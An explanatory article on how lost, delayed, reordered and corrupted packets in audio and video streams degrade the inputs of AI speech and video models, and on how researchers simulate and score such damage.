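# How lost, reordered and damaged data in video and audio streams affects AI models

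## What happens to video and sound on the way to a model?

Many of the AI models that transcribe speech, label the action in a video or hold a spoken conversation run on servers, so a network has to carry sound and pictures to them from the microphone and camera. The data travels in packets, small blocks that are sent separately. Networks lose some packets, delay others, deliver some out of order and occasionally corrupt one. Telephone and video engineers have long studied how these faults affect human listeners and viewers. Speech recognition researchers also began studying them early, and *Automatic speech recognition over error-prone wireless networks* (Tan, Dalsgaard and Lindberg, 2005) reviewed an already sizeable body of work. Research on video models is newer. *Lost in Transmission* (Chang and Fu, 2022) described network faults as relatively understudied compared with sensor noise,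 blur and bad weather. Since then, assistants that take live sound and video from a phone have made models depend on ordinary mobile connections.

What the model receives depends on how the software along the way handles a fault. The same lost packet may become a stretch of silence, a repeated picture, a smear of colour or only a short delay. Following one second of speech and one second of video from the sensor onwards shows where each of these comes from.

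### From the sensor to the packet

Video and sound are both too large to send uncompressed. *Hello, GenAI?* (Cheng, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) puts uncompressed call audio at over 700 kilobits per second. A codec, which compresses the signal for sending and decompresses it on arrival, reduces that to a few tens of kilobits per second.

Opus, the default codec for calls in web browsers, cuts speech into frames of 20 milliseconds and compresses each one. A sender can put each frame in its own packet, which makes 50 packets a second, or put several frames in one packet. Cheng and colleagues captured the traffic of six AI calling apps between February and May 2025. ChatGPT sent a packet about every 20 milliseconds, while Instagram and Messenger sent one about every 60. The longer interval saves bandwidth, but a single lost packet probably removes 60 milliseconds of speech, which is enough to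 lose a short consonant.

Video needs far more data than sound and a different kind of compression. Successive frames are mostly alike, so codecs such as H.264, which Chang and Fu focused on, store a few whole frames, called keyframes, and describe the others by their differences from earlier frames. Even so, a frame rarely fits into one packet. *Make a Video Call with LLM* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured ChatGPT's video chat at nearly 2,000 kilobits per second and 20 to 30 frames per second. At a common packet size of about 1,200 bytes, that works out to seven to ten packets per frame.

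### Loss, corruption and reordering

Most packet loss comes from congestion. When a router receives more traffic than it can forward, its queue fills and it discards packets. The packet loss rate is the share of packets that never arrive or arrive too late to use. At a 1% loss rate, a second of speech sent in 50 packets has about a 40% chance of losing at least one, if losses are independent.

Real losses often cluster. Engineers call the loss of several consecutive packets burst loss, and it affects speech differently from scattered loss. If each packet holds 20 milliseconds of audio, losing ten in a row removes a continuous 200 milliseconds, roughly a syllable, while losing ten scattered packets leaves ten separate 20-millisecond gaps.

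Corruption, in which some bits of a packet flip on the way, is rarer. Tan and colleagues note that bit errors seldom happen on packet networks such as the internet, and that they were more frequent on the circuit-switched mobile networks of the time. Those that do occur mostly turn into packet loss as well. *RTP* (Schulzrinne, Casner and colleagues, 2003) sets out the internet standard for carrying live media, which normally relies on the layer beneath it to provide a checksum, a short number computed from the packet's contents. If the receiver computes a different number, it discards the packet.

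Packets can also arrive out of order. BlogGeek.me's *Packet Reordering* lists the usual reasons: packets take different routes, wait in queues of different lengths, or are resent and arrive alongside newer ones. This could in principle scramble the words of a sentence. RTP guards against it by giving every packet a sequence number and a timestamp, which the receiver uses to rebuild the original order and spacing.

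### The jitter buffer and concealment

The receiver rebuilds the stream in a jitter buffer, which holds packets briefly so that late ones can still be put in order. Suppose the buffer holds 60 milliseconds of speech, and packets arrive in the order 101, 103, 102. If packet 102 is 40 milliseconds late, the buffer places it ahead of 103 and the output is exactly what the sender encoded. If it is 80 milliseconds late, it arrives too late to be used. *NetEq*, the audio buffer in a widely used implementation of the WebRTC standard for live calls, then discards the packet even though its contents are undamaged. Reordering therefore normally reaches a model as a little extra delay or as loss, and hardly ever as sound in the wrong order.

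A longer buffer catches more late packets but delays the conversation more. moq.dev's *OpenAI's WebRTC Problem* (2026), a critique by an engineer who rewrote WebRTC servers at Twitch and Discord, gives the range for WebRTC audio as 20 to 200 milliseconds. The buffer adjusts itself within such limits, and BlogGeek.me's *NetEQ* lists stretching and compressing the sound among the buffer's functions. A model can therefore receive a vowel slightly longer than the speaker's, even when no packets are lost.

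If a packet is still missing when it is needed, the receiver has to cover the gap, which is called concealment, or packet loss concealment (PLC) for audio. Tan and colleagues list the simple methods used before audio reaches a speech recogniser: insert silence or noise, repeat the last good piece, interpolate between the pieces on either side, or splice those pieces together.

The choice between silence, repetition and splicing changes the model's input. Many speech models work from a spectrogram, which charts the sound's energy at each pitch over time, or from features derived from one. The European standard that Tan and colleagues describe computes a new set of features every 10 milliseconds. Losing a 20-millisecond packet therefore affects about two of these sets directly, and disturbs a few neighbouring ones whose analysis windows overlap the gap. Silence leaves an empty stripe in the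 spectrogram, which can resemble the brief closure of the lips before a "p". Repetition draws out the previous sound. Splicing leaves no stripe, but everything afterwards comes early, and a short word may lose its middle.

A loss can also damage the audio that follows it. Speech codecs generally encode each frame partly by reference to earlier frames, so after a loss the decoder briefly relies on incorrect data. Tan and colleagues give this dependence as the reason transmission errors degrade codec speech more than they degrade independently coded speech features.

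### How one lost packet damages many video frames

Video frames depend on each other much more strongly. The decoder rebuilds a difference frame from the frame before it, so a fault in one frame carries into the next. This error propagation continues until a new keyframe arrives.

Take 10 packets per frame and a packet loss rate of 1%, with independent losses and without any concealment or resending. A frame arrives complete only if all ten of its packets do, so the share of frames that the losses hit directly is

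1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096, or 9.6%.

Now let a keyframe and 29 difference frames form a group in which each frame depends on the last. The second frame is clean only if 20 packets have all arrived, the third only if 30 have, and the thirtieth only if all 300 have. The chance of a clean picture falls from 90% for the first frame to 37% for the tenth and 5% for the thirtieth. The average over the group is

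(0.99¹⁰ + 0.99²⁰ + … + 0.99³⁰⁰) ÷ 30 ≈ 0.30.

About nine frames in thirty stay clean, although the network touched fewer than one in ten.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. With a keyframe every 10 frames, about 60% of frames stay clean. At a loss rate of 0.1%, a 30-frame group keeps about 86%. But a keyframe holds a whole picture, so it needs more packets than the frames around it. If it takes 50, then at the original loss rate it has about a 40% chance of damage, and the clean share of the group falls to 20%. Burst loss leaves more frames clean, since the same number of lost packets falls on fewer frames. "Clean" is also a strict test, because a missing packet may spoil only a strip of wall behind the person the model is meant to watch.

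What the damage looks like depends on the type of frame it began in. Chang and Fu streamed videos over simulated network links and obtained smears, bands of colour and blocky patches that changed from frame to frame. They attribute these mainly to corrupted keyframes. The decoder keeps applying later differences to a wrong picture, and the blocks drift with whatever is moving. Loss in the difference frames removes motion instead, so the picture seems to freeze or repeat. Receivers built for video calls often freeze by design, holding the last good picture until they can decode a new one.

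In the same simulations, low bandwidth also caused temporal truncation, the loss of frames from the end of a clip. The worst link had 4.77% packet loss and a bandwidth of 0.57 megabits per second. It cut the median clip length in Something-Something V2, a collection of short videos of people handling objects, from 4.17 seconds to 0.08 seconds, little more than a single frame. Some files would no longer open.

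There is also some evidence of this damage outside the laboratory. In a random sample of 400 videos from Kinetics-400, a standard collection of clips for training and testing action recognition, Chang and Fu found blocky patches of the same kind on a wrestler's shadow, a baby's head and a hand. No one can be certain of the cause from the picture alone, and they call these corruptions "apparent". If they are right, models have already been learning from some network damage.

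### Which frames reach the model

Video models seldom process every frame. Chang and Fu tested some models on eight frames from each video and others on ten short clips. Such sampling can miss damaged frames. In a ten-second video at 30 frames per second, a flaw that lasts for one frame has less than a 3% chance of appearing in eight evenly spaced samples. But if the error propagates for a full second, until the next keyframe, that chance rises to about 80%.

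Sampling does not compensate for truncation. If only the beginning of an action arrives, a sampler that spreads eight frames across the received video will take all eight from the beginning, and the model will get no frame showing how the action ended. If the video freezes, the sampled frames will show too little movement or none.

Live assistants often send few frames. Xu and colleagues measured about one per second for Gemini and for xAI's Grok, and note that the model itself may process fewer. At that rate, losing one frame leaves a two-second gap in what the model receives. Each frame can also span many packets, which makes it more likely to be damaged. Grok's stream ran at nearly 2,000 kilobits per second, which implies roughly 200 packets per frame at one frame per second. If lost packets were not resent, a 1% loss rate would leave only about 13% of such frames intact.

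### Noise, blur and ordinary compression

Video can lose quality even when every packet arrives, because noise and motion blur enter at the camera and compression discards fine detail. Chang and Fu compared their damaged videos with corruptions such as heavy JPEG compression and pixelation in ImageNet-C, a widely used test of image models on degraded pictures. Those corruptions look consistent across the whole frame, whereas network damage is local, has abrupt edges and changes over time. Similarly, background noise covers speech that is still there, while a lost packet removes the speech. Good results on noisy or blurred input are therefore weak evidence that a model will handle packet loss well.

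A weak connection often makes the whole picture coarse without any packets being lost, because some apps respond to it by compressing harder. The model then receives video with ordinary compression damage, even though the network caused it.

### Transports: a gap or a delay

We have assumed so far that a lost packet stays lost, but that depends on the transport, the set of rules two computers use to exchange packets.

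RTP usually runs on top of UDP, a simple transport that sends each packet once and does not check whether it arrives. Schulzrinne and colleagues state that RTP itself does not guarantee delivery. Applications can resend lost packets, and video calls commonly do. *WebRTC for Voice AI*, a 2026 overview by the consultant BlogGeek.me, reports that advanced conferencing systems routinely request missing audio packets again but voice AI services do not. A speech packet lost on the way to a voice AI service therefore leaves a gap for concealment to fill.

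With TCP, the transport protocol behind most web pages, the receiver acknowledges the data it gets and the sender resends whatever goes unacknowledged. All the data eventually reaches the application, but it must be delivered in order, so everything behind a lost packet has to wait for the replacement. This is called head-of-line blocking. A single resend can be quick. Cheng and colleagues measured average round trips of 11 to 69 milliseconds between phones in the United States and the servers that first received the apps' traffic. The delay grows when packets are lost in long bursts or the link is slower than the stream. Audio still produces the same spectrogram as on a perfect connection, but later. With live video, the delay can mislead a model, because the newest picture it has may show a scene that has since changed.

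QUIC is a newer transport that also resends lost data within a stream, but other streams do not have to wait for it. QUIC also has an optional mode that does not resend lost data, so knowing that a service uses QUIC is not enough to tell how it handles loss.

The two measurement studies of 2025 found no common approach among the large companies. Cheng and colleagues captured the apps' network traffic during voice calls, and Xu and colleagues captured it during video chats in August and September.

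| App | Voice calls | Video chat | Video frames sent per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | RTP over UDP | RTP | 20–30 |
| Gemini | TCP or QUIC | QUIC | about 1 |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | TCP | not tested | – |
| Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp (Meta) | RTP over UDP | not tested | – |
| Grok | not tested | modified RTP | about 1 |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | not tested | RTP | 6 |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | not tested | RTP | 10 |

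Gemini's voice calls switched between TCP and QUIC from day to day without any update to the app, which suggests that Google was comparing the two. The QUIC calls used HTTP/3, which ordinarily runs over reliable streams, but because the calls were encrypted, an outsider can't confirm that the audio was sent that way. Companies can change transports without notice, so these observations may no longer hold. OpenAI later confirmed ChatGPT's transport in *How OpenAI delivers low-latency voice AI at scale* (Zhang and McDonald, 2026), which describes a voice service built on WebRTC. WebRTC carries its media over RTP.

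The moq.dev post criticizes that choice. It argues that WebRTC drops late audio to keep human conversation brisk, whereas someone asking an AI a question would rather wait another 200 milliseconds than lose part of the question. Zhang and McDonald are concerned instead with network delay, which they say people notice at once as awkward pauses and clipped interruptions. Measurements by Cheng and colleagues lend the post some support. Gemini took about three seconds to begin its answer, and sending the speech in larger batches over TCP accounted for only 150 to 250 milliseconds of that. As models answer faster, that delay will become a larger share of the wait. The disagreement depends largely on how often lost audio changes an answer, and neither side gives figures for that.

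Cheng and colleagues concluded that none of the six apps turned speech into text on the phone, because the load on the phone's processor stayed flat during calls, whereas running Android's own speech recogniser raised it by 156%. Sending text would have made the transport matter much less. The apps send sound instead, and it is exposed to loss mainly between the phone and the company's servers. At OpenAI, according to Zhang and McDonald, the user's WebRTC connection ends at a service at the edge of the network, which converts the media into simpler internal formats for the models. BlogGeek.me reports that speech systems beyond that point mostly exchange uncompressed audio over WebSocket, which runs on TCP, so little more should be lost.

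By then, any filler from the first leg is part of the waveform. Unless the edge service passes on a record of which packets were missing, the model cannot directly distinguish 20 milliseconds of filler from recorded speech. Zhang and McDonald do not describe how their service fills gaps. They built it on Pion, a separate implementation of WebRTC, so it may not conceal loss the way NetEq does.

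## How is transmission damage simulated and scored?

To measure how lost packets affect a model, researchers need a clean copy and a damaged copy of the same recording. Videos and calls damaged in real use seldom come with a clean original, so researchers damage clean recordings on purpose. Their methods range from blanking out a few frames to reproducing the packet losses from real calls. The more realistic methods take more care to run and also have faults.

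### Blanking out frames and speech

The crudest method alters the decoded sound or pictures directly. For example, a script overwrites 20 milliseconds of speech with zeros, or deletes, repeats or shuffles video frames. In *A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models*, Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues froze random frames to imitate buffering. They also reversed clips, shuffled them and skipped frames.

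Such tests are quick and repeatable, and the experimenter knows which moments are missing. They work well for measuring how much a model depends on the order of events or on seeing the end of an action. But they leave out the codec and therefore error propagation, so deleting a frame does not damage the frames after it.

Some benchmarks alter pixels rather than the compressed data. Schiappa and colleagues used impulse noise, a scatter of wrong pixels, as a stand-in for bit errors. *Bitstream Action Recognition is Byte Modeling* (2026) objects that transmission errors affect the compressed data, not the decoded image. This is a good objection for compressed video, because altering pixels also fails to reproduce the way errors spread during decoding. Research on video repair often simulates damage in a similar way, by cutting drawn shapes out of intact frames. *Bitstream-corrupted Video Recovery*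 (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that real damage has irregular edges and leaves part of the content in place.

### Damaging the compressed file

Liu and colleagues compressed their videos with H.264, removed pieces of the compressed data and decoded what remained. Three numbers control the damage: the probability that a frame loses data, the position of the missing piece within the frame's data, and the size of that piece. In one version the probability was 1/16, or an average of one loss per group of 16 frames. Nearly 30% of all frames came out damaged, so each loss affected about four frames besides the one that lost data. Blanking out frames after decoding would not have reproduced this spread.

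They did not damage the headers, the short passages that tell the decoder how to read the rest of the stream, because damage there can lose a run of frames or stop decoding. That makes sense for a collection meant to test repair methods, which need some surviving video to repair. But if the collection is used to test a recognition model, the test leaves out the worst failures.

*Towards Bitstream-corrupted Harsh Visual Understanding* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts the simulator from *Bitstream Action Recognition is Byte Modeling*. The simulator divides the file into segments and selects each segment with probability p. It then corrupts each byte in the selected segments with probability q, either by flipping one of its bits or by deleting it. The share of bytes affected is p × q, which is 0.75% at the light setting, 2.5% at the medium and 5.25% at the heavy. Each setting comes in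 two versions, with and without protection for essential structural information.

It is doubtful that flipping bits or deleting scattered bytes simulates network damage well. On ordinary packet networks, a flipped bit usually causes the whole packet to be lost, although *Bitstream Action Recognition is Byte Modeling* argues that corruption can reach any byte of a transmitted file. Single missing bytes scattered through a file look more like damage from a failing disk. Removing one continuous piece about the size of a packet is closer to what happens on a network. *Towards Dependable Optical Flow* (2024), a benchmark for models that estimate how each pixel moves, injected errors with the video tool FFmpeg and described the result only as a diagnostic proxy for link failures.

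Damaging a file also doesn't reproduce timing effects, such as packets arriving late, jitter buffers treating late packets as lost, and apps lowering their video quality in response.

### Streaming through an emulated link

An emulator is software that delays and drops real packets between two programs. Chang and Fu streamed each video in real time from a computer to itself through an emulator called Mahimahi. They set the link's loss rate, bandwidth, delay and queue length, and whether arrival times varied. The simulation therefore includes the effects of splitting video into packets, overflowing queues and a real decoder.

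It also brings in settings that can dominate the result. In one check by Chang and Fu, a model labelled 64.8% of short action clips correctly when the queue had no limit, 60.0% when it held at most ten packets and 4.8% when it held at most one. A control run over an unimpaired link is just as important. On a set of object-tracking videos, one tracker scored 70.5 on the original files and 61.6 after they had crossed a clean UDP link. If Chang and Fu had compared their bad links with the original files, they would have blamed the network conditions for an 8.9-point drop caused by the streaming set-up.

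The emulator may also fail to produce the losses specified in its settings. In *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G*, Bouazizi (2026) examined the test platform behind a study by 3GPP, the body that writes mobile network standards. The platform uses NetEm, the usual Linux network emulator, which has a "correlation" setting that seems to offer clustered losses. Bouazizi ran NetEm's algorithm for ten million draws at 0.1% loss and 25% correlation and got no losses. With the settings at 5% loss and 15% correlation, the actual loss rate was 0.71%.

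Variable delay caused a different problem because NetEm delays each packet separately, so later packets can arrive before earlier ones. Bouazizi reports measurements by the company ATEME in which about 65% of packets arrived out of order on a profile meant to represent a good urban 5G connection. Real mobile networks can put packets back in order before passing them on, so a tester who relied on the profile's label would mistake the effects of severe reordering for those of good 5G.

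### Replaying recorded losses

A loss trace is a record of which packets arrived and which did not. In *INTERSPEECH 2022 Audio Deep Packet Loss Concealment Challenge*, Diener, Sootla and colleagues (2022) applied traces from Microsoft Teams calls to podcast speech. They cut the traces into ten-second segments with at least one loss and grouped them by longest burst of losses: up to 120 milliseconds, 120 to 320, and 320 to 1,000. Researchers still use these traces, for example in *Self-Supervised Test-Time Tuning for Packet Loss Concealment* (2026).

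Diener and colleagues used real loss timings but simulated the damage crudely, replacing each lost segment with zeros and leaving out encoding, buffering and time-stretching. They also discarded bursts of loss longer than a second, which are presumably the most likely to remove a whole phrase. Because they sampled evenly across levels of loss, an average over the collection does not describe an average Teams call. Choosing which packets to lose is a separate problem from working out what their loss does to the signal, so a test can handle one realistically and not the other.

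Other traces record capacity instead of loss. In Mahimahi's format, each line marks a moment when the network could have delivered a packet (*A DualPI2 Module for Mahimahi*, 2026). Replaying such a trace reproduces the changing capacity of a mobile connection, which fixed settings cannot. In *CellTwin*, Wan, Xie and Jamieson (2026) found a serious flaw in this approach. A 5G base station shares out capacity according to how much data is waiting for each phone, and the recording software floods the link to find its limit, so the trace shows how the network responds to a flood. When they replayed such a trace to a video player competing with a heavy download, the player settled on 4K video, but on the live network it got far less capacity and chose a much lower quality. A data transfer that used the Copa algorithm to set its pace ran about four times too fast in replay.

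An AI assistant that sends one picture a second is even less like a flood of packets. Testing over a live mobile network avoids this mismatch, but testers can't repeat the same conditions for a second model. Replaying recorded network conditions is better for comparing models, while live tests are better for finding out how often a deployed model will fail.

### Loss models

Without a recorded loss trace, the tester needs a rule for choosing which packets to drop. The simplest rule drops each packet independently with a fixed probability. Testers usually imitate burst loss with the Gilbert model, which switches between a good state, where every packet arrives, and a loss state, where none does. After each packet, the model moves from good to loss with probability p, or from loss to good with probability r. It is a Markov model, meaning that the next state depends only on the current one.

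Over a long run, moves into the loss state must balance moves out of it. If L is the share of packets lost, then (1 − L) × p = L × r, which gives

L = p ÷ (p + r).

Each lost packet has probability r of being the last in its burst, so the mean burst length is

B = 1 ÷ r.

Testers usually start from the loss rate L and the average burst length B, then calculate r = 1 ÷ B and p = L × r ÷ (1 − L). For 5% loss in bursts averaging five packets, r is 0.2 and p is 0.05 × 0.2 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.0105. If each packet carries 20 milliseconds of speech, the average gap lasts 100 milliseconds.

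Independent loss at the same rate is very different to listen to, or to transcribe:

| | Independent, 5% | Gilbert, 5%, mean burst of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 21 ms | 100 ms |
| Gaps in ten seconds of speech | about 24 | about 5 |
| Gaps of 100 ms or more | about one in 19 hours | about two in ten seconds |
| Two-second utterances that arrive whole | 0.6% | 33% |

Either column could appear in a paper as "5% packet loss". Independent loss leaves a few tiny gaps in nearly every utterance, while bursts leave a third of short utterances intact and remove a syllable or more from others.

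Users can easily enter the desired loss rate as p by mistake. With r at 0.2, setting p to 0.05 to get 5% loss produces 20% loss. Bouazizi found this error in the 3GPP platform, where a profile labelled 1% implied 2.78% loss and one labelled 3% implied 6.98%.

The Gilbert–Elliott model is a more general version in which both states can lose packets, at rates l₁ in the good state and l₂ in the bad. The overall loss rate is then

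L = (r × l₁ + p × l₂) ÷ (p + r).

A two-state loss model does not always produce bursts. *Every Packet Counts* (2026), a study of image compression, set the chance of moving from the good state to the bad one (p) to 0.417 and the chance of moving back (r) to 0.973. Its loss rates were 5.2% in the good state and 38% in the bad state, for an average of 15%. If the model takes one step per packet, the bad state lasts barely longer than one packet on average. The chance of losing the packet after a lost one is then about 9%, lower than the average, so the losses are more spread out than if they were independent.

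*τ-Voice* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, evidently uses "burst" to mean a bad spell during which most frames still arrive. Its bad state drops only 20% of frames, the average loss rate is 2%, and bursts last 100 milliseconds. Each drop removes 150 milliseconds of audio, so a single gap can outlast a burst.

### Scores for the task

For a model that names the action in a video, accuracy is the share of clips it labels correctly. For speech, the standard score is the word error rate (WER):

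WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken.

Suppose someone says "please move the meeting to nine fifteen on Friday" and the recogniser writes "please move meeting to nine fifty on a Friday". It has deleted "the", substituted "fifty" for "fifteen" and inserted "a". The word error rate (WER) is these three errors divided by the nine words spoken, or 33%. Only the substitution changes the meeting time, but all three errors count equally. The WER can exceed 100% when the recogniser inserts extra words. If "stop" is transcribed as "thank you for watching", one substitution and three insertions give a WER of 400%. Some studies report word accuracy, which is 1 − WER.

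Schiappa and colleagues define two further scores to compare models whose accuracy on clean videos differs. Let A be a model's accuracy on clean videos and D its accuracy on damaged ones, both in percent.

Absolute robustness = 1 − (A − D) ÷ 100

Relative robustness = 1 − (A − D) ÷ A = D ÷ A

On the worst link in Chang and Fu's tests, one action recognition model's accuracy fell from 69.4% to 23.4%, a drop of 46 percentage points. Its absolute robustness is 1 − 0.46 = 0.54. Its relative robustness is 23.4 ÷ 69.4, or about 0.34, which means it kept about a third of its accuracy.

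Absolute robustness makes weak models look more robust than they are. A model that gets only 20% right on clean videos can lose at most 20 points, so it can never score below 0.80. Relative robustness corrects for that but ignores guessing. Bouazizi reports a test with four possible answers to each question, in which one model scored 50.4% on an undamaged stream and 27.2% when 30% of packets were lost. Its relative robustness is 0.54, but blind guessing on the damaged stream would get 25% right, which would give 0.50. Subtracting 25 points from both accuracies before calculating relative robustness lowers the model's score to 0.09.

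Yi, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions*, built Mini Kinetics-C, a test set with 12 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. Its scores are averages:

- PC, performance under one kind of corruption, is the mean accuracy over the five severities.
- mPC is the mean of PC over all 12 kinds.
- rPC is mPC ÷ clean accuracy.

Packet loss is only one of the 12 types of damage, alongside fog, rain, motion blur and others, so a high mPC is little evidence that a model copes with network problems. The packet loss column has to be read separately. A model that performs poorly can also have a high rPC. A model that Yi and colleagues trained on foggy videos scored only 41.6% on clean clips and 41.8% on damaged ones, but its rPC of 100.5% was the best in the comparison. A model trained on clean clips scored 65.8% on the damaged ones,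 but its rPC was only 83.4%.

### Why a good picture or a pleasant voice can still score badly

Engineers already had many scores for damaged media, but these don't measure whether a model got the right answer. PSNR is computed from the average squared difference between the pixels of two images. VMAF combines measures of fidelity, lost detail and change between frames. PESQ compares a degraded speech recording with the original and estimates how listeners would rate it. Opinion scores are ratings from actual listeners or viewers. Researchers mainly validate the automatic scores by checking how well they agree with human ratings (*Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision*, 2025).

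PSNR can be lower for a harmless change than for damage that hides the action in a video. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a smear that shifts 1% of the pixels by 50 levels gives a mean squared error of 25 and a PSNR of 34 decibels. Brightening the whole picture by 10 levels gives a mean squared error of 100 and a PSNR of 28 decibels, which counts as worse. But if the smear covers a hand turning a key, it removes the action, while the extra brightness probably doesn't affect whether a model can recognize it.

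For speech, PESQ aligns the two recordings in time before comparing them, so a constant delay doesn't lower the score, though it matters in a live conversation. PESQ is also very sensitive to gaps. In tests reported in *MAPSS* (2025), a paper on evaluating systems that separate overlapping speakers, it fell by more than half its range before packet loss reached 5%. A recogniser's errors need not follow the same curve. *Perceptually Better, Semantically Worse* (2026) looked for a PESQ threshold that would separate safe from unsafe clips for voice systems built on language models, and found none. With simulated echo, 82.3% of the clips with above-median PESQ changed the language model's output. With noisy speech, and with speech processed to remove reverberation, 84% to 88% of the clips with below-median PESQ left the output unchanged. That study was about speech enhancement, so it is indirect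 evidence about packet loss.

Concealment, which fills gaps left by lost audio, is another reason listener ratings and word accuracy can disagree. A natural-sounding filler pleases a listener even if it contains the wrong consonant, while an unpleasant silence may fall between two words and not affect recognition. In the challenge run by Diener and colleagues, the entry with the best listener rating resulted in word accuracy no better than filling the gaps with silence. *Enhanced ASR Robustness to Packet Loss with a Front-End Adaptation Network* (2024) notes that most concealment research has tried to improve PESQ and a related measure of intelligibility rather than recognition.

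Diener and colleagues ranked entries by the mean of word accuracy and a rescaled listener rating. Among the ranked teams, word accuracy ranged only from 0.83 to 0.88, while the rescaled rating ranged from about 0.56 to 0.82, so the ranking depended mostly on the listener ratings.

### Where tests go wrong

Some videos will not open after a bad transmission, and leaving them out of the score can understate the damage. If 40 of 100 videos are unreadable and the model labels 48 of the other 60 correctly, its accuracy is 80% on the readable videos but 48% on all the videos sent. Chang and Fu's main results cover only videos that stayed readable on all six of the links they emulated. This keeps the comparison between links fair but excludes the most badly damaged videos. In their test of models that trace the outlines of objects, only one clip remained. Two links had cut that clip to under 0.2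 seconds, and on both of them one model scored 97.1, slightly above its result on clean videos. Chang and Fu warn that this evaluation may be too lenient.

Shortened clips can also make the task easier. One tracker scored 61.6 on full-length videos over a clean link but 91.3 when it received only the first 0.2 seconds of each, because objects hardly have time to move or disappear in such a short clip. Lower bandwidth therefore raised the score by shortening the clips. A fair comparison requires either counting the missing frames as failures or cutting the clean videos to the same length.

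When frames are lost, the labels no longer line up with the frames received. The third frame received may be the fifth frame sent, so a tracker could lose marks for correctly locating the object in the picture it was given. Chang and Fu dealt with this by matching each received frame to the most similar of the next few clean frames and using that frame's label, though a badly smeared frame may match the wrong one. With this method, if the picture freezes for a second, the model still gets credit for locating the object where it was a second ago. That is the right way to test whether a model can read a damaged picture, but a robot or a live assistant needs the object's present position, so labels for those uses should give its position at the current time.

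Two laboratories can also apply identical damage and get different videos. A standard decoder may reject a badly damaged file that a more permissive one turns into partial pictures, and Huang and colleagues used permissive decoding when standard decoding failed. Concealment, jitter buffer length and keyframe interval also affect the resulting video, so a paper that reports only the loss rate omits much of the experimental setup.

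An average score can hide the damage done by bursts of loss. A model that makes a few errors in every clip can have the same mean as one that fails completely on a tenth of them. To show the effect of long bursts, *Error-Resilient Semantic Communication for Speech Transmission over Packet-Loss Networks* (2025) held average loss at 10% and reported the 10th percentile of PESQ, the level that the worst tenth of speech segments fall below. The same could be done with WER. Results also depend on where the losses fall, since a burst may hit a pause or a name. *Every Packet Counts* repeated its test ten times, and one competing method's results varied widely depending on which packets were lost. The 3GPP video test used 125 questions per condition without reporting repeated runs. With so few questions, the margin of error on an accuracy near 50% is about nine points either way, which is larger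 than many of the differences a tester would hope to detect.

### A protocol for a sound test

1. Choose the task score before the test, and treat PSNR, VMAF, PESQ or opinion scores as extra information.
2. Encode the clean recordings with the codec, packet size and keyframe interval of the service in question, and drop whole packets.
3. Use recorded loss traces where they exist. Otherwise use a Gilbert model at two or more burst lengths for each loss rate, with independent loss for comparison.
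4. Save every loss pattern and give the same ones to every model. Use at least ten patterns per recording, so that no result depends on where one burst fell.
5. Measure loss rate, gap lengths, delay and reordering at the receiver, and report those figures beside the settings.
6. Run the original files and a clean link as separate controls.
7. If the model runs on a company's servers, mix the network conditions in random order. Bouazizi found that one provider's chat service took 19.5 seconds on average with no impairment and 9.8 seconds on an emulated 5G link, probably because the load on the provider had changed between runs.
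8. Count unreadable files and missing answers as failures, and give the score on readable files separately.
9. Publish the decoder, its version, the concealment method and the buffer settings.
10. Report the score for each loss rate and burst length, with the worst tenth of clips as well as the mean. Calculate the margin of error from the differences between each clip's clean and damaged results, and treat clips cut from the same recording as one group.

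## How much does packet loss harm video recognition?

In tests that Chang and Fu ran in 2022, losing one packet in a thousand made almost no difference to video models. Losing one in a hundred lowered their scores by 1% to 16%, depending on the task and the videos, and losing one in ten lowered them by 37% to 64%. These are probably still the most detailed figures on the subject, but they come from models from 2021 or earlier. Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover driving and drone video, mostly with other tasks and other kinds of damage, and they confirm only part of the older work.

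### Scores at each loss rate

Chang and Fu streamed H.264 video over an emulated link whose only impairment was packet loss, and varied the loss rate. Their main task was action recognition, in which a model gives each clip one label, such as "feeding fish". The model was TSN (Temporal Segment Networks), which takes frames from across the clip, classifies each one and averages the results. They ran it on samples of Kinetics-400 and Something-Something V2 and on two older collections of short action clips, UCF101 and HMDB51.

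For tracking, a model called PrDIMP followed a single object through each video. Its score, out of 100, rises with the overlap between the box it draws and the object's true position. For segmentation, a model built on Meta's image encoder DINO outlined objects. Its score averages the overlap between the outlined areas and the actual objects with the accuracy of the outlines' edges.

| Task and videos | No loss | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 20% |
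|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, Kinetics-400 sample | 69.4 | 66.8 | 60.4 | 24.5 | 12.5 |
| Recognition, UCF101 | 80.3 | 79.9 | 77.1 | 50.7 | 32.0 |
| Recognition, HMDB51 | 59.3 | 59.1 | 58.5 | 35.4 | 24.6 |
| Recognition, Something-Something V2 sample | 34.4 | 33.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 | 11.2 |
| Tracking, OTB-2015 | 61.6 | 61.0 | 51.8 | 25.6 | 16.4 |
| Segmentation, DAVIS | 81.7 | 77.8 | 68.2 | 40.8 | 7.1 |

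The baselines in the first column were measured in different ways. The 69.4% for Kinetics is the model's accuracy on the full collection, but the loss tests used a sample of 2,000 clips. Elsewhere in the same study, TSN scored 67.2% on the clean sample. Against that baseline, 1% packet loss lowers accuracy by 6.8 percentage points instead of 9.0, and relative robustness is 0.90 instead of 0.87. The tracking baseline is the score after a clean UDP link, while the segmentation baseline is the score on the original files. The segmentation score fell to 77.8 at 0.01% loss and stayed there at 0.1%, so the streaming set-up probably caused most of the initial drop.

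At 1% packet loss, recognition accuracy falls less than the number of damaged frames would suggest. In the earlier example, with ten packets per frame and a keyframe every 30 frames, 1% loss left only 30% of frames clean. TSN still kept about 90% of its accuracy on Kinetics at that loss rate. The test clips may have needed fewer packets per frame, which would leave more frames clean. Damaged frames also usually retain plenty of useful information. For example, a smear across a swimmer leaves the pool visible. TSN also averages over several frames, which can limit the effect of one bad frame.

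At 10% packet loss, that protection fails because, under the same assumptions, only about 2% of frames are clean, too few to outvote the damaged ones. Some clips may also have failed to open. In these tests a missing clip counted as a wrong answer, so the lower scores may reflect both damaged frames and missing clips.

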